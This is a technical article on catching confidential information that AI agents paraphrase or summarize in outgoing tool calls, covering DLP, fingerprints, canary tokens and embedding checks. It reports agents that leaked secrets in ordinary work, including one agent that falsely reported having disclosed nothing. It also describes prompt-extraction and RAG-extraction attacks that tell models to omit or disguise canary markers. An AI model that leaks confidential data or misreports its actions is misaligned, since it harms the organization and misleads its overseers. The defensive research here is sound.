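# Detecting Paraphrased and Summarized Secrets in What an AI Agent Sends

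## What is checked when an agent sends text, and what counts as a leak

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can search a mailbox, open files and query a database, and it can send an email, publish a post or make a web request. Organizations give agents access to confidential material because much office work requires it, but an agent with that access can also pass the material to people who should not have it. In this setting, a secret is information that a given recipient is not allowed to learn. For example, an employee's salary is a secret in an email to a customer but not in one to the payroll office.

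An agent makes a verbatim leak when it sends a secret in its original characters, and a transformed leak when it sends the same information in different words, such as in a paraphrase or a summary. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, a collection of official definitions, describes data loss as the exposure of sensitive information. Both count as leaks because exposure does not depend on wording.

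### From source to send point

An agent discloses information in three steps. First, it calls a tool to read a source, which may be a file, a message, a database or another tool's result. The model then writes new text from everything it has read, both sensitive and harmless. Last, it fills in the arguments of another tool call, which for an email are the recipient, the subject, the body and any attachments. When that call runs, the text leaves the system. This call is the send point, which the security literature calls a "sink".

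A content check is a rule or a model that reads the outgoing text, with or without a stored copy of the secret, and decides whether to let it leave. Developers often put the check at the send point because an agent may read hundreds of sources over dozens of steps but have only two or three tools that can send anything out. Network security used the same arrangement before agents existed. DShield's *Critical Control 15*, for example, puts the inspecting device just before the firewall, where outgoing traffic comes together.

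Current agent software lets developers add such a check. In OpenAI's development kit, a programmer can attach a "tool guardrail" to a tool, and the guardrail can block a call before the tool runs. OpenAI's sample code rejects any call whose text contains "sk-", the first characters of a common type of access key. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a hook that inspects a call's parameters after the model has chosen them and cancels the call if they break a rule. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* advertises similar controls that work without changes to the existing code of agents and tools, so a security team can add one to an agent that someone else built.

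Where a check runs determines which messages it covers. OpenAI's kit also has output guardrails, which examine an agent's final answer and run only for the last agent in a workflow. An email sent halfway through a task is a tool call, so a check on the final answer would miss it. A check also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, describes an agent that handled a refund request. The agent noted that it must not disclose the customer's internal risk flags, included them in its reply to the customer, and then reported that it had revealed none. For emails, the study therefore judged leaks on the arguments of the sending call.

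### What data-loss prevention looks for

Data-loss prevention (DLP) products and methods inspect data for sensitive content and block its unauthorized release. *Data Loss Prevention* (Liu and Kuhn, 2010) described the problem before language models. A typical enterprise sent and received millions of emails and moved thousands of files every day, and it held data that customers and regulators expected it to protect. The sender then was usually an employee, who might attach the wrong spreadsheet or paste a page of a plan into a chat.

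In *Understanding and Selecting a DLP Solution*, a guide for buyers, Rich (2007) distinguished content from context by comparing a message to a letter. Context is the envelope, including the sender, recipient, origin, size and format, and content is what a product finds inside. Rich argued that context alone was too weak, citing a product that tracked files by the server they came from and missed every copy it had not tracked. Provenance tracking, which records the sources a piece of data derives from, applies the older idea of tracking data by its origin to agents.

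Most of the techniques in the guide suit material that stays the same when it moves. Pattern matching finds card numbers, database comparison finds customer records, and comparison with a registered document finds excerpts of a few sentences. Rich acknowledged that comparing whole files was useless once someone had edited the file, and that excerpt matching failed against ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places. For loosely defined content, such as talk that resembles insider trading, vendors built dictionaries and rules by hand, and these were very prone to misses and false alarms.

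Employees who copied and pasted text rarely exposed these limits. A language model rewords nearly everything it handles, even when no one is trying to evade a filter, so rewording, the exception in 2007, is now normal. Microsoft has since extended its DLP controls to agents' actions. This is the right place to inspect text, but it is unclear how well the controls handle rewritten text.

### Four kinds of secret

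How much damage rewriting does to a secret depends on what the secret consists of.

A *fixed string*, such as a password, an access key or a card number, is useful only if every character is correct. A *record* is a set of details about one person or thing, such as a customer's name, address and payment history. A *fact*, such as a company's decision to close a plant, is true however it is phrased. A *conclusion* is what a reader can work out from facts, even if nobody wrote it down.

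A fixed string, such as a key, no longer works once it is reworded. A summary that mentions "the key for the payment server" tells the recipient that a key exists but gives no access. The risk is that an agent copies the key whole into text it has otherwise reworded, or encodes it in a way the recipient can undo. A customer record can be reworded much more and still leak information. Even if its fields are reordered and reformatted, and the street is replaced with the neighborhood, a reader may still recognize the customer and learn about their unpaid bills.

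Facts survive rewriting best because a good paraphrase keeps them, so exact matching can miss a leak. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), an evaluation of privacy leakage in agent pipelines, reports that 100 of 200 annotated samples leaked something useful. Exact matching recovered a piece of the private text in 88 of those and nothing in the other 12. The share of leaks it misses would be higher for agents that summarize more and copy less.

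A rewrite can also remove a secret, so text derived from a secret source is a leak only if it still contains the secret information. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, describe a sentence that is rewritten twice. "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication" becomes a resolved issue in a "flagship project", and then "Improved login security". They call this semantic laundering because the restriction on the original sentence is lost while its meaning is kept. They are right about the bug, but if the secret is that Titan exists, a customer who reads the last version does not learn it, and blocking that version would protect nothing.

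A conclusion that readers can infer is the hardest kind of leak to trace to a specific phrase. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) describes an email about a student's health. A small model rewrote the email and removed some of the explicit wording, but left phrases about respiratory care, environmental triggers and clearance for activities. A second model, acting as judge, found that two of the three private items could still be reconstructed from those phrases. A version that passed gave a general update, confirmed that the student could join normal school activities, and recommended following the existing care plan.

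### The Arden memo and five outgoing texts

An invented example illustrates these differences. A confidential board memo at Arden Foods reads: "Arden Foods will buy Halden Systems for $84 million and announce it on 12 March." Halden is one of Arden's software suppliers. Arden's agents write to people outside the company, none of whom may learn of the purchase from Arden before that date. Here are five texts the agents might send.

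- **Text A**, a copied sentence: "Arden Foods will buy Halden Systems for $84 million and announce it on 12 March."
- **Text B**, a paraphrase: "Arden is acquiring Halden. The price is a little under eighty-five million dollars, and the news comes out in the second week of March."
- **Text C**, a one-line summary inside a longer email: "Hello Priya, thank you for the new quote for our spring staff day. We would like the larger room and lunch for forty, with a vegetarian option. Could you hold both dates for now? The Halden purchase becomes public in mid-March and our directors may be tied up that week. Please send the invoice to the usual address. Best wishes, Tom"
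- **Text D**, advice that follows from the memo without stating it: "I would wait until the second half of March before signing a new three-year contract with Halden Systems."
- **Text E**, the same fact from a press report, sent by an agent that never opened the memo: "According to this morning's paper, Arden Foods is to buy Halden Systems for $84 million and will announce the deal on 12 March."

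Text A is a verbatim leak. Text B repeats little of the memo's wording beyond the two company names and the month, but the recipient learns nearly as much from it. In Text C, the leak is one sentence in a message that is otherwise about lunch. It leaves out the price, the exact day and even the buyer, but the email comes from Arden, so Priya can infer who the buyer is.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated office tasks for agents, includes a case much like text C. An agent had to negotiate a discount on a software renewal, and the material it retrieved included a board memo about a planned acquisition. The agent told the vendor about the acquisition to argue for a lower price, since more staff would mean more licenses.

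Text D discloses a conclusion. Someone who does business with Halden may guess from it that something will happen in March, and if the advice came from the memo, information from the memo has leaked to an outsider. But a manager who had never heard of the deal could write the same sentence because of something ordinary, such as a new price list in spring. Text E has almost the same wording as text A but leaks nothing, because the agent only repeated what the paper had printed.

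### Leaks in ordinary work

Any of these texts can leak a secret without an attacker or a disloyal agent. People often ask agents to summarize, and a faithful summary carries over whatever its source contains. In one task from Baek and colleagues' study, an assistant has to send a meeting recap to all five attendees, two of them from a supplier, and the meeting notes include an internal reminder to decide whether to sue that supplier. A complete summary would reveal the reminder to the supplier, so the agent has to notice that it should send different summaries to different readers.

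The study covered twelve routine tasks with no attacker. Between 15 and 58 percent of runs were both fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute running the test. When one agent wrote public help articles from internal support records, it met every criterion for correctness but only 58 percent of those for safety.

Fu and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 and also found that models that conveyed more of the necessary information tended to leak more. The models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16 to 51 percent of cases. Urging the agent to be thorough raised the leak rate.

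Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports similarly poor results from a newer experiment by the security company Cyberhaven, in which five models had to publish a product report. Confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs. Three open-weight models accounted for 57 of these, and only 16 of the 57 exposed an entire confidential file. Cyberhaven sells data-security software and tested a single simulated company, so the overall rate may not hold in other settings. The share of leaks that exposed a whole file is more informative for anyone who relies on file matching.

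Human approval did little to help in that experiment. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends pausing for a person's consent before sensitive actions, but this safeguard depends on the person learning what is about to be sent. In 69 of the 87 disclosures in Cyberhaven's test, the agent had never mentioned the confidential material to the user.

Sometimes an agent cannot know that it holds a secret. In an example from Wu and Gong, a marketing agent receives an engineering log about a bug fix in the "Titan module" and mentions the fix in a customer newsletter. Only the research department's records show that Titan is a restricted codename. An agent that knows it holds a secret can still leak it. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes models that were told a secret word, instructed not to reveal it, and asked to write a short story. No story contained the secret word, but a model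 hiding "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument of glowing wood, and one hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader smashing furniture. The smallest models showed no such leakage, while larger ones in two model families leaked at rates of 83 to 84 percent.

### Counting a check's errors

A content check can fail by letting a leak through or by stopping a harmless message, and three measures describe how often it does so. Suppose a company's agents send 10,000 messages in a week, 50 of which are leaks, and a check flags 40 of the leaks and 199 harmless messages.

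| Measure | Calculation | Result in this week |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | leaks flagged ÷ all leaks | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages | 199 ÷ 9,950 = 2% |
| Precision | leaks flagged ÷ all messages flagged | 40 ÷ 239 = 17% |

Harmless messages outnumber leaks by about 200 to one, so even with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, five out of six alarms are false. On a test set with equal numbers of leaks and harmless messages, the same check would have a precision (the share of alarms that are real leaks) of 98 percent. Precision therefore means little unless the reader knows how common leaks were in the test.

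The same caution applies to the F1 score, which many papers report. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or twice their product divided by their sum. Wu and Gong give an F1 of 0.65 for rule-based DLP, 0.85 for filtering by prompt and 0.95 for their own system, on a benchmark with 160 violations and 40 legitimate cases. A check that flagged every case would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. That is higher than the scores for rule-based DLP and filtering by prompt, but the check would be useless in practice because it would flag every legitimate case too.

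The overall rate of agreement with human reviewers can also hide that most errors are of one kind. Fu and colleagues found that their automatic judge of leaks matched the majority view of three people in 88 percent of cases. Of the 43 mismatches, 38 were leaks that the people saw and the judge missed, and only 5 were false alarms. Anyone using that judge could trust most of its alarms but could be much less confident that text it didn't flag was free of leaks.

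## Matching known strings: patterns, fingerprints and canary tokens

The simplest content checks search outgoing text for strings of characters that an organization can specify in advance. The organization may know only the secret's format, such as sixteen digits in a row, or it may have a copy of the secret or have planted a marker beside it. These checks take a fraction of a second, and a reviewer can see exactly which characters triggered an alarm. They all require the agent to have copied something, but some still work after more rewriting than others.

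### Patterns with a checksum

A regular expression describes a set of strings. The expression `\d{16}` matches any sixteen digits in a row, so it can find a card number that nobody has registered. But a loose expression also matches unrelated text. The sample guardrail described earlier, which rejects any tool call containing "sk-", would also reject an email offering a "risk-free" trial. A safer expression would require "sk-" to start a word and be followed by a long run of letters and digits.

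Card numbers allow a stricter test because the issuer calculates the last digit from the others. The Luhn test checks that digit. Starting from the right, double every second digit, and subtract 9 from any result above 9. Then add up all the digits, including those left as they were. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In its documentation for Purview, a suite of data-protection tools, Microsoft uses 4485 3647 3952 7352 as a sample card number:

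| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 4 8 5 | 3 6 4 7 | 3 9 5 2 | 7 3 5 2 |
| After doubling | 8 4 7 5 | 6 6 8 7 | 6 9 1 2 | 5 3 1 2 |
| Sum | 24 | 27 | 18 | 11 |

The total is 80, so the number passes. If the last digit were 3, the total would be 81 and the number would fail.

Purview's built-in credit card rule, defined in Microsoft's *Credit card number*, requires 14 to 19 digits, with or without separators, that pass the Luhn checksum. It excludes the reserved numbers banks use for testing. The checksum rules out nine in ten random numbers, because only one final digit fits the digits before it. If a retailer's agents send 5,000 sixteen-digit tracking numbers a day, about 500 will still look like valid cards. In the forum thread *Microsoft Default Credit Card Number is not working effectively*, an administrator complains that the rule flags transaction numbers, tracking IDs and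 Microsoft's own support tickets. Administrators can exclude particular strings, such as a known test number, but they can't list in advance every tracking number that will pass by chance.

### Exact data matching

A company that holds its secrets in a table can search for the actual values. Exact data matching does this in four steps:

1. An administrator exports the sensitive records, one row per customer, and normalizes the columns so that "555-0134" and "555 0134" become the same value. Netskope, a security vendor, lets the administrator choose whether to treat each column as text or as a number.
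2. A tool hashes each value. A hash function turns any input into a code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and a slightly different input gives an unrelated one. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* describes a tool that also mixes in a salt, an extra value that makes ready-made lists of hashes useless to a thief, before it uploads the table.
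3. When a message goes out, the product picks out candidate strings, normalizes and hashes them in the same way, and looks up the resulting codes.
4. The product raises an alarm if enough values from one row appear together.

With this method, the DLP service can recognize a customer's account number without storing it in readable form. But anyone who obtained the salt could hash every possible US Social Security number, because there are fewer than a billion. Netskope's description of the hashes as irreversible is therefore too strong for short values.

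Exact matching removes most of the false alarms that patterns produce by chance. Microsoft's *Create and manage exact data match sensitive info types* gives the example of a check that flags only the customer account numbers in a company's own database. That database can hold up to 100 million rows, and the company can refresh it daily to keep the check current as its customers change.

Names and dates of birth need more care because many people share them. Trellix's *Exact data matching* warns that a match on one field can easily be false, whereas matches on two fields from the same record suggest the text concerns that person. Trellix's rules let an administrator set how many fields must match and how close together they must be.

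This requirement makes paraphrased records hard to catch. Suppose a row reads "Maria Kowalska, 14 Mill Lane, account 20418837, owes $2,310", and an agent writes, "Ms. Kowalska on Mill Lane still owes us a little over two thousand dollars." Only the surname matches exactly. A rule that requires two matching fields would miss this message, although it tells the recipient who owes money and roughly how much. Requiring only one field would catch it, but would also flag every other message that mentions anyone named Kowalska.

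### Fingerprints from overlapping word sequences

Memos and contracts have no fields, so a fingerprint represents a document by its short word sequences. The Arden memo has fifteen words, counting "$84" and "12" as one word each, so it contains thirteen overlapping three-word sequences. The first three are "Arden Foods will", "Foods will buy" and "will buy Halden". A check stores the sequences' hashes, splits each outgoing message the same way, and measures the share of the memo's sequences that appear in the message.

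Storing every hash from a large archive takes a lot of space. In 2003 Saul Schleimer, Daniel Wilkerson and Alex Aiken published a method called winnowing, which stores only some of the hashes but still finds every long match. It slides a window along the list of hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. Neighboring windows often share their smallest hash, so with windows of four hashes the method keeps about two-fifths of the list.

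If two documents share a six-word passage, they share its four three-word sequences, which fill one window. The smallest hash in that window is the same in both documents, so the check finds the match. Keeping every third hash by position would not guarantee a match, because adding one word at the start of a message would shift every later position.

Text A, the copied sentence, contains all thirteen of the memo's sequences, an overlap of 100 percent. Text B, the paraphrase, contains none of them and doesn't share even a two-word sequence with the memo. Any threshold above zero therefore misses text B, and a threshold of zero flags every message the company sends. Text E, the harmless sentence based on a press report, shares six of the thirteen sequences, or 46 percent, so a threshold of 30 percent would block it and let the paraphrased leak through.

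Administrators can set Purview's document fingerprinting to that threshold. According to Microsoft, an administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent template, and the product stores a hash that represents its wording. For partial matches, the administrator chooses how much of the text must match, between 30 and 90 percent. Microsoft suggests 50, 70 and 90 percent for low, medium and high confidence, and advises raising the threshold after many false alarms and lowering it after many misses. Neither adjustment would help with text B of the Arden texts.

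The feature works well for forms because every completed copy repeats the form's fixed wording, but it suits other documents less well. A template needs at least 256 characters, and the Arden sentence has only 80. If the sentence were in a 1,000-word memo, an agent that copied it exactly would match only 13 of the memo's 998 sequences, or 1.3 percent. To catch excerpts, a check should measure the length of the copied passage instead of its share of the document.

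### Matches that allow gaps

Changing one word in a sentence breaks three three-word sequences. Subsequence matching tolerates such changes better because it allows gaps. A substring of "flower" has to be continuous, like "low", while a subsequence only has to keep the letters in order, like "foe". The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest list of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between. For the memo and text B, it is "Arden, Halden, million, and, March", which is five of the memo's fifteen words.

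The table below gives both measures for all five texts and for an invented office notice, "Arden Foods will close its Leeds office for repairs and reopen it on 15 March." Each hyphenated term counts as one word.

| Text | Three-word sequences shared (of 13) | Longest common subsequence (of 15 words) | Leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, copied sentence | 13 (100%) | 15 (100%) | Yes |
| B, paraphrase | 0 | 5 (33%) | Yes |
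| C, summary in an email | 0 | 2 (13%) | Yes |
| D, advice | 0 | 2 (13%) | If it came from the memo |
| E, press report | 6 (46%) | 13 (87%) | No |
| Office notice | 1 (8%) | 8 (53%) | No |

Allowing gaps raises text B's score above zero, but the office notice scores higher. Both are business announcements with a company name, a few common words and a date in March. If the company set the threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase, it would also block the notice.

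Before language models became common, researchers used a related method to detect leaks that software had altered on the way out. *Fast Detection of Transformed Data Leaks*, by Shu, Zhang and colleagues, showed that comparing sets of short sequences ignores their order. If the secret is "abcdefg", a message containing "efg", "cde" and "abc" in separate places matches three of the secret's five three-letter sequences without revealing it. Their method instead aligns the secret with the message and looks for the stretch where they match best in order, allowing for insertions and changed characters.

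One test used fifty emails from the archive of the energy company Enron as the secrets and sent them through WordPress, which replaced each space with a plus sign. Alignment caught every altered email, while set comparison caught 63.8 percent. The paper reports false positives of 0.8 percent for alignment and 8.9 percent for set comparison, but its formula calculates these as shares of all alarms, not of harmless messages.

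In a harder test, Shu and colleagues randomized one byte in every eight. The set method used eight-byte sequences and found nothing, because almost every sequence contained a changed byte. Alignment used three-byte sequences, many of which were unchanged, and caught more than 80 percent of the leaks. It also recognized fragments as short as 32 bytes, or about six words.

The method handled replaced characters, inserted formatting tags and missing pages. Moving passages around reduced its accuracy, and its designers limited it to accidental leaks. In 2015, accidental leaks usually kept most of the original characters. But an agent that accidentally leaks a secret in paraphrase replaces the words, which leaves little matching text to align.

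### What a perfect copy filter let through

Some of the first evidence that language model output gets past copy filters came from research on training data. Models sometimes reproduce passages from that data, and developers tried to stop this by blocking exact matches. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, for example, had an option to block suggestions that overlapped with public code by about 150 characters.

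Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter filter to test what such blocking could achieve. Before the model added a token (a word or piece of a word), the filter checked whether it would complete a ten-token sequence from a stored list of training text. If so, the model had to choose another token. The list was a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored item but occasionally reports a match for something it doesn't contain. It needed only 1.6 gigabytes for a collection of about 800 gigabytes, partly because it left out text that was rarely repeated.

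The filter reduced copying, but some output was still so close to the original that a person would call it a copy. The models misspelled a word, changed the punctuation or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the memorized passage. Similarly, Copilot would not complete a well-known function from the video game Quake, but produced it when the prompt used French variable names or put the code in comments. The models wrote near-copies because those were the next most likely text, not because anyone had instructed them to evade a filter.

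If an agent is free to try again after a check at its send point blocks an email, the agent may rewrite the email and send a version that no longer matches any known string. A developer should therefore treat a blocked message as a reason to stop the task or ask a person, and should at least limit retries.

### Canary tokens

Besides missing paraphrases, fingerprints cannot distinguish text E from a leak. A canary token is a unique marker, such as a random string, that someone plants in a source and that has no reason to appear anywhere else. It can distinguish the two if the agent copies it. If the Arden memo contained a token that turned up in an email, the company would know that the text came from the memo rather than a newspaper.

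Developers put canary tokens in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work, or in each passage the agent retrieves. A company can also add an invented customer to its database and watch for that customer's account number, which works well with exact data matching.

Exact matching looks for the marker character by character, while fuzzy matching first removes differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation, and may then allow a few wrong characters. This adds almost no false alarms when the markers are random. For a marker of sixteen hexadecimal digits, allowing up to two wrong digits matches only 27,241 of about 18 billion billion possible strings. Fuzzy matching helps if the agent garbles the marker, but not if it leaves the marker out. Encoding the text can also hide a marker. A check can reverse common encodings first, but it can't try every possible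 one.

A chat system often shows an answer while the model is still writing it, so a marker may arrive in pieces. If one block of text ends in "7f3a9" and the next begins with "c41e", searching each block separately will miss "7f3a9c41e". With a sliding window, the system holds back each block until the next one arrives, searches the two together, and releases the first only if the search finds nothing. Blocks must be at least as long as the longest marker. Email doesn't need a sliding window because the whole text is available before the sending call runs.

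### A test on leaked system prompts

In principle, a canary token should work best when an attacker gets a model to repeat its instructions word for word. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested this with Vigil and Rebuff, two open-source tools that detect attacks on language models. Both tools put a random marker in front of the system prompt and raise an alarm if the marker appears in an answer. Gakh and Bahsi built an agent on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and wrote 11,000 prompts in eleven classes, all of which had extracted the agent's system prompt.

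With default settings, Vigil's marker check caught none of the 11,000 leaks. Gakh and Bahsi write that Rebuff's default check caught none either, though their results table shows a 1 percent detection rate in four of the eleven classes. The leaked output contained the model's instructions but not the marker at the top of them.

Gakh and Bahsi suggest that the model did not process the marker as part of its instructions. Vigil encloses the marker in symbols that resemble code comment symbols, which may cause a model to skip the text inside. Moving Vigil's marker to the middle of the system prompt made no difference.

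Rebuff's check improved only with an added sentence telling the model that the marker was a secret, to be included only when someone asked for its instructions. Detection then rose to an average of 72 percent, ranging from 41 to 94 percent depending on the class.

That sentence turned the check into a test of whether the model follows an instruction about the marker. The test is useful against an attacker who asks for the system prompt, but it does little when an agent summarizes a board memo for a supplier, because nobody has asked for the system prompt and nothing prompts the model to mention the marker.

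### Markers in retrieved documents

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, put the markers in the confidential material itself. Their system, CanaryRAG, protects retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a private collection and gives them to a model along with the user's question. The attacker in their study tries to rebuild the collection by asking repeated questions.

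CanaryRAG inserts random strings at the beginning of sentences in the retrieved passages, searches the streamed answer for them with a sliding window, and stops the answer if it finds them. In parallel, a separate, lightweight model receives the same question plus an instruction to reproduce the passages. Its answer, which the user never sees, should contain the strings. If most of them are missing, the user's question probably contains an instruction to suppress or disguise them, so CanaryRAG stops the first answer in this case too.

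The second run made a large difference against attackers who knew about the markers:

| Attack | Detected by markers alone | Detected with the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Prompt tells the model to omit markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Prompt tells the model to disguise its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Without a defense, the stronger of two attacks recovered 97.4 percent of the passages in a medical collection. With CanaryRAG, it recovered 1.6 percent, even though the attacker had up to 1,500 attempts and the system never locked anyone out. At most 0.15 percent of ordinary questions set off false alarms, and users waited hardly any longer, though the second run nearly doubled the computation.

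These are good results for bulk copying, but an agent's email is a different problem. A passage counted as recovered only if the output was close to the original in both meaning and wording. For wording, the output had to score above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which divides twice the length of the longest common subsequence by the combined length of the two texts. Text B would score 10 ÷ 39, or 0.26, so it would not count as recovered, although it reveals the whole deal. Xie and colleagues say they aim to prevent large-scale reconstruction and do not promise to protect any single fact.

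The low false-alarm rate also depends on the property that makes markers miss paraphrases, which is that an answer can use the content of a retrieved passage without repeating its marker. Ordinary answers do this. An agent that tells a supplier about the Halden purchase in its own words also leaves the marker out, so a check for markers can't distinguish its message from an ordinary answer.

It is less clear how the second run would treat a request for a summary. If the request leaves the markers in place, the leak gets through, but if it removes them, CanaryRAG will block harmless summaries too.

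### Why random markers disappear, and whether planted facts last longer

A model summarizing a memo uses words that convey the memo's content. A random string conveys nothing about the purchase, so there is no reason to include it. A paraphrase can replace "buy" with "acquire" and keep the meaning, but a string like "7f3a9c41e" has no synonyms, so it is either copied exactly or dropped. Xie and colleagues chose random strings because they had observed that models almost never repeat them in normal answers.

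A planted false fact has a better chance of surviving because it has a meaning. Mapmakers have long drawn fake streets to catch competitors who copy their maps. Arden could similarly add to its memo, "The board's working name for the purchase is Larkspur." An agent might then write about "the Larkspur deal", and a simple search for the word would find it. If each copy of the memo had a different invented name, the name would also show which copy had leaked.

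This advantage is plausible, but none of the tests described here measured it. It also depends on the summary keeping the name. Text C leaves out the price and even the buyer, so it might well leave out a working name. An invented name is a better choice than an invented number, because an agent can turn "$84.3 million" into "under eighty-five million", which can only be found by a check that compares meaning.

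People and agents may believe a planted fact, which is not a risk with random strings. A false price could end up in a budget, and a false date could lead someone to miss a deadline. The safest choice is a detail that nobody will act on. Even then, an alarm shows only that the planted detail got out, and the rest of the memo could leak without triggering one.

### Which secrets suit string matching

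String matching works best for fixed strings, because a check can usually find any copy that would help a thief. A company that keeps a list of its live keys should search for the hashes of those keys as well as the general pattern. It should also search across several messages to the same recipient, since an agent can send half a key in one email and half in the next.

String matching detects leaked records as long as an identifier such as an account number survives. It also finds passages copied from documents, which were present in 88 of the 100 leaks in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*. This is a good reason to run a string check first and reserve slower checks for the messages it doesn't flag.

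For a fact like the Halden purchase, Arden could still use the crude method of holding every outgoing message that contains the word "Halden". This would catch texts A to D, including the paraphrase and the advice, but it would also hold text E and every routine email about the software that Arden buys from Halden. The method is practical only when the word is rare. A company that gives a deal an unusual codename and uses it consistently can search for that name with few false alarms, but the search will miss messages in which the agent replaces the name with a description.

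## Comparing meaning with embeddings

Rewording a secret changes most of its characters but keeps most of its meaning, so an embedding check compares meanings. It converts the secret and the outgoing message into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how close the lists are. This can connect "will buy" with "is acquiring", which string matching can't do. But closeness is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose the score at which to stop a message. Two texts can also score high for reasons unrelated to a leak.

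### From a text to a similarity score

An embedding model, or encoder, turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and widely used free encoder, splits the text into tokens, calculates a list of numbers for each token based on the token and the words around it, and averages those lists into a single list of 384 numbers. As *Context-Aware Search and Retrieval Under Token Erasure* (2026) explains, developers train such models so that texts with related meanings end up close together.

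The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text, (3, 4) for one text and (4, 3) for another. The top of the fraction is 12 + 12 = 24. Both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1, and embeddings at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), score 0.

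In practice, unrelated texts rarely score 0, and their typical score depends on the encoder. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared sentences with one another within a collection of scientific papers and within *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The average similarity was about 0.2 with one encoder, 0.4 with another and 0.8 with a third, although the three perform about equally well in practical tasks. A score of 0.8 would be unusually high with the first encoder but ordinary with the third, so a developer who changes the encoder has to set the threshold again.

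### How the check runs

An embedding check at the send point works like this:

1. An administrator splits each confidential document into chunks of a few sentences.
2. The encoder turns every chunk into an embedding, and the system stores it.
3. When the agent tries to send a message, the system splits the message into passages and embeds each one.
4. The system calculates the cosine similarity between every passage and every stored chunk.
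5. If the highest score exceeds the threshold, the system flags the message and shows which chunk it matched.

The stored embeddings need as much protection as the documents, because an embedding can reveal the text behind it, whereas a hash of a long text is practically impossible to reverse. SONAR, for example, is an encoder with a matching decoder that can turn an embedding back into a sentence. *SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov et al., 2025) tested this on short queries and reports an average ROUGE-L score of 0.88 between the rebuilt sentences and the originals, where an exact copy would score 1. SONAR's designers built it to allow decoding, so other encoders may be harder to reverse.

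### Dilution in long messages

An embedding of a whole email is a compromise between all its sentences. The more the sentences differ, the less the embedding resembles any one of them. Gao and colleagues call this semantic dilution and derive a formula for it. Suppose a text has k sentences, their embeddings all have length 1, and their average similarity to one another is s. If the text's embedding is the average of theirs, its average similarity to its own sentences is

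√((1 + (k − 1) × s) ÷ k)

A ten-sentence message with an s of 0.33 can contain a secret sentence word for word and score only about 0.63 against it.

A leaked sentence scores below this average when the rest of the email is about something else. For example, an email might contain nine sentences about catering that have a similarity of 0.5 to one another and 0.1 to a tenth, leaked sentence about an acquisition. With the same averaging, the whole email scores 0.74 against each catering sentence but only 0.27 against the leaked one.

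Real encoders read the whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentence embeddings, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the prediction still held. They repeatedly joined ten sentences into one text, choosing sentences that were consecutive, spaced apart or random. The more the sentences' embeddings differed from one another, the further the text's embedding lay from theirs, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

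*Lost in a Single Vector* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on document search. In one test, a query asks about a short fact in a long text, and the search succeeds if that text ranks first. For texts of more than 4,000 tokens, the best of four encoders succeeded 23 percent of the time when it embedded each text as a whole. Splitting the texts into chunks of 1,024 tokens, embedding each chunk separately and averaging the embeddings raised its success rate to 74 percent.

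The chunks were averaged to keep one embedding per document, as standard search systems do. A leak check can instead keep every chunk's embedding and use the highest similarity score, so that sentences about catering don't lower the score of the sentence about the acquisition. NeuroTaint, a tracking system described in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), does this with the documents an agent has read. The outgoing message also needs splitting, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default ignores everything after the first 256 tokens and would otherwise miss a leak at the end of a long email.

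Chunks can also be too small. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, chunks of 128 tokens gave slightly worse results overall than no chunking. The best size for a leak check may be different, since a leak can be a single sentence and the check doesn't average its chunks. But a fragment like "it becomes public in mid-March" means little without the sentence that names Halden. One solution is to embed both single sentences and groups of three, from the secret and the outgoing text alike, and keep the highest score.

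Matching the lengths also helps because a difference in length may itself lower the score of two texts that mean the same thing. Zinkovich and colleagues found that one number in a SONAR embedding tracks the length of the text almost perfectly.

### Setting a threshold from unrelated text

One way to choose a threshold is to measure how high two texts score when neither could have come from the other. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan et al., 2026) did this for a benchmark of methods that stop language models from reproducing books. It used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to compare 500 passages from five novels, including *Dracula* and *Moby-Dick*, with 500 from five other books. The scores averaged about 0.33, with a standard deviation of about 0.095.

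If such scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, only one in 1,000 is more than 3.09 standard deviations above the average. The threshold for that error rate is

0.33 + 3.09 × 0.095 ≈ 0.62

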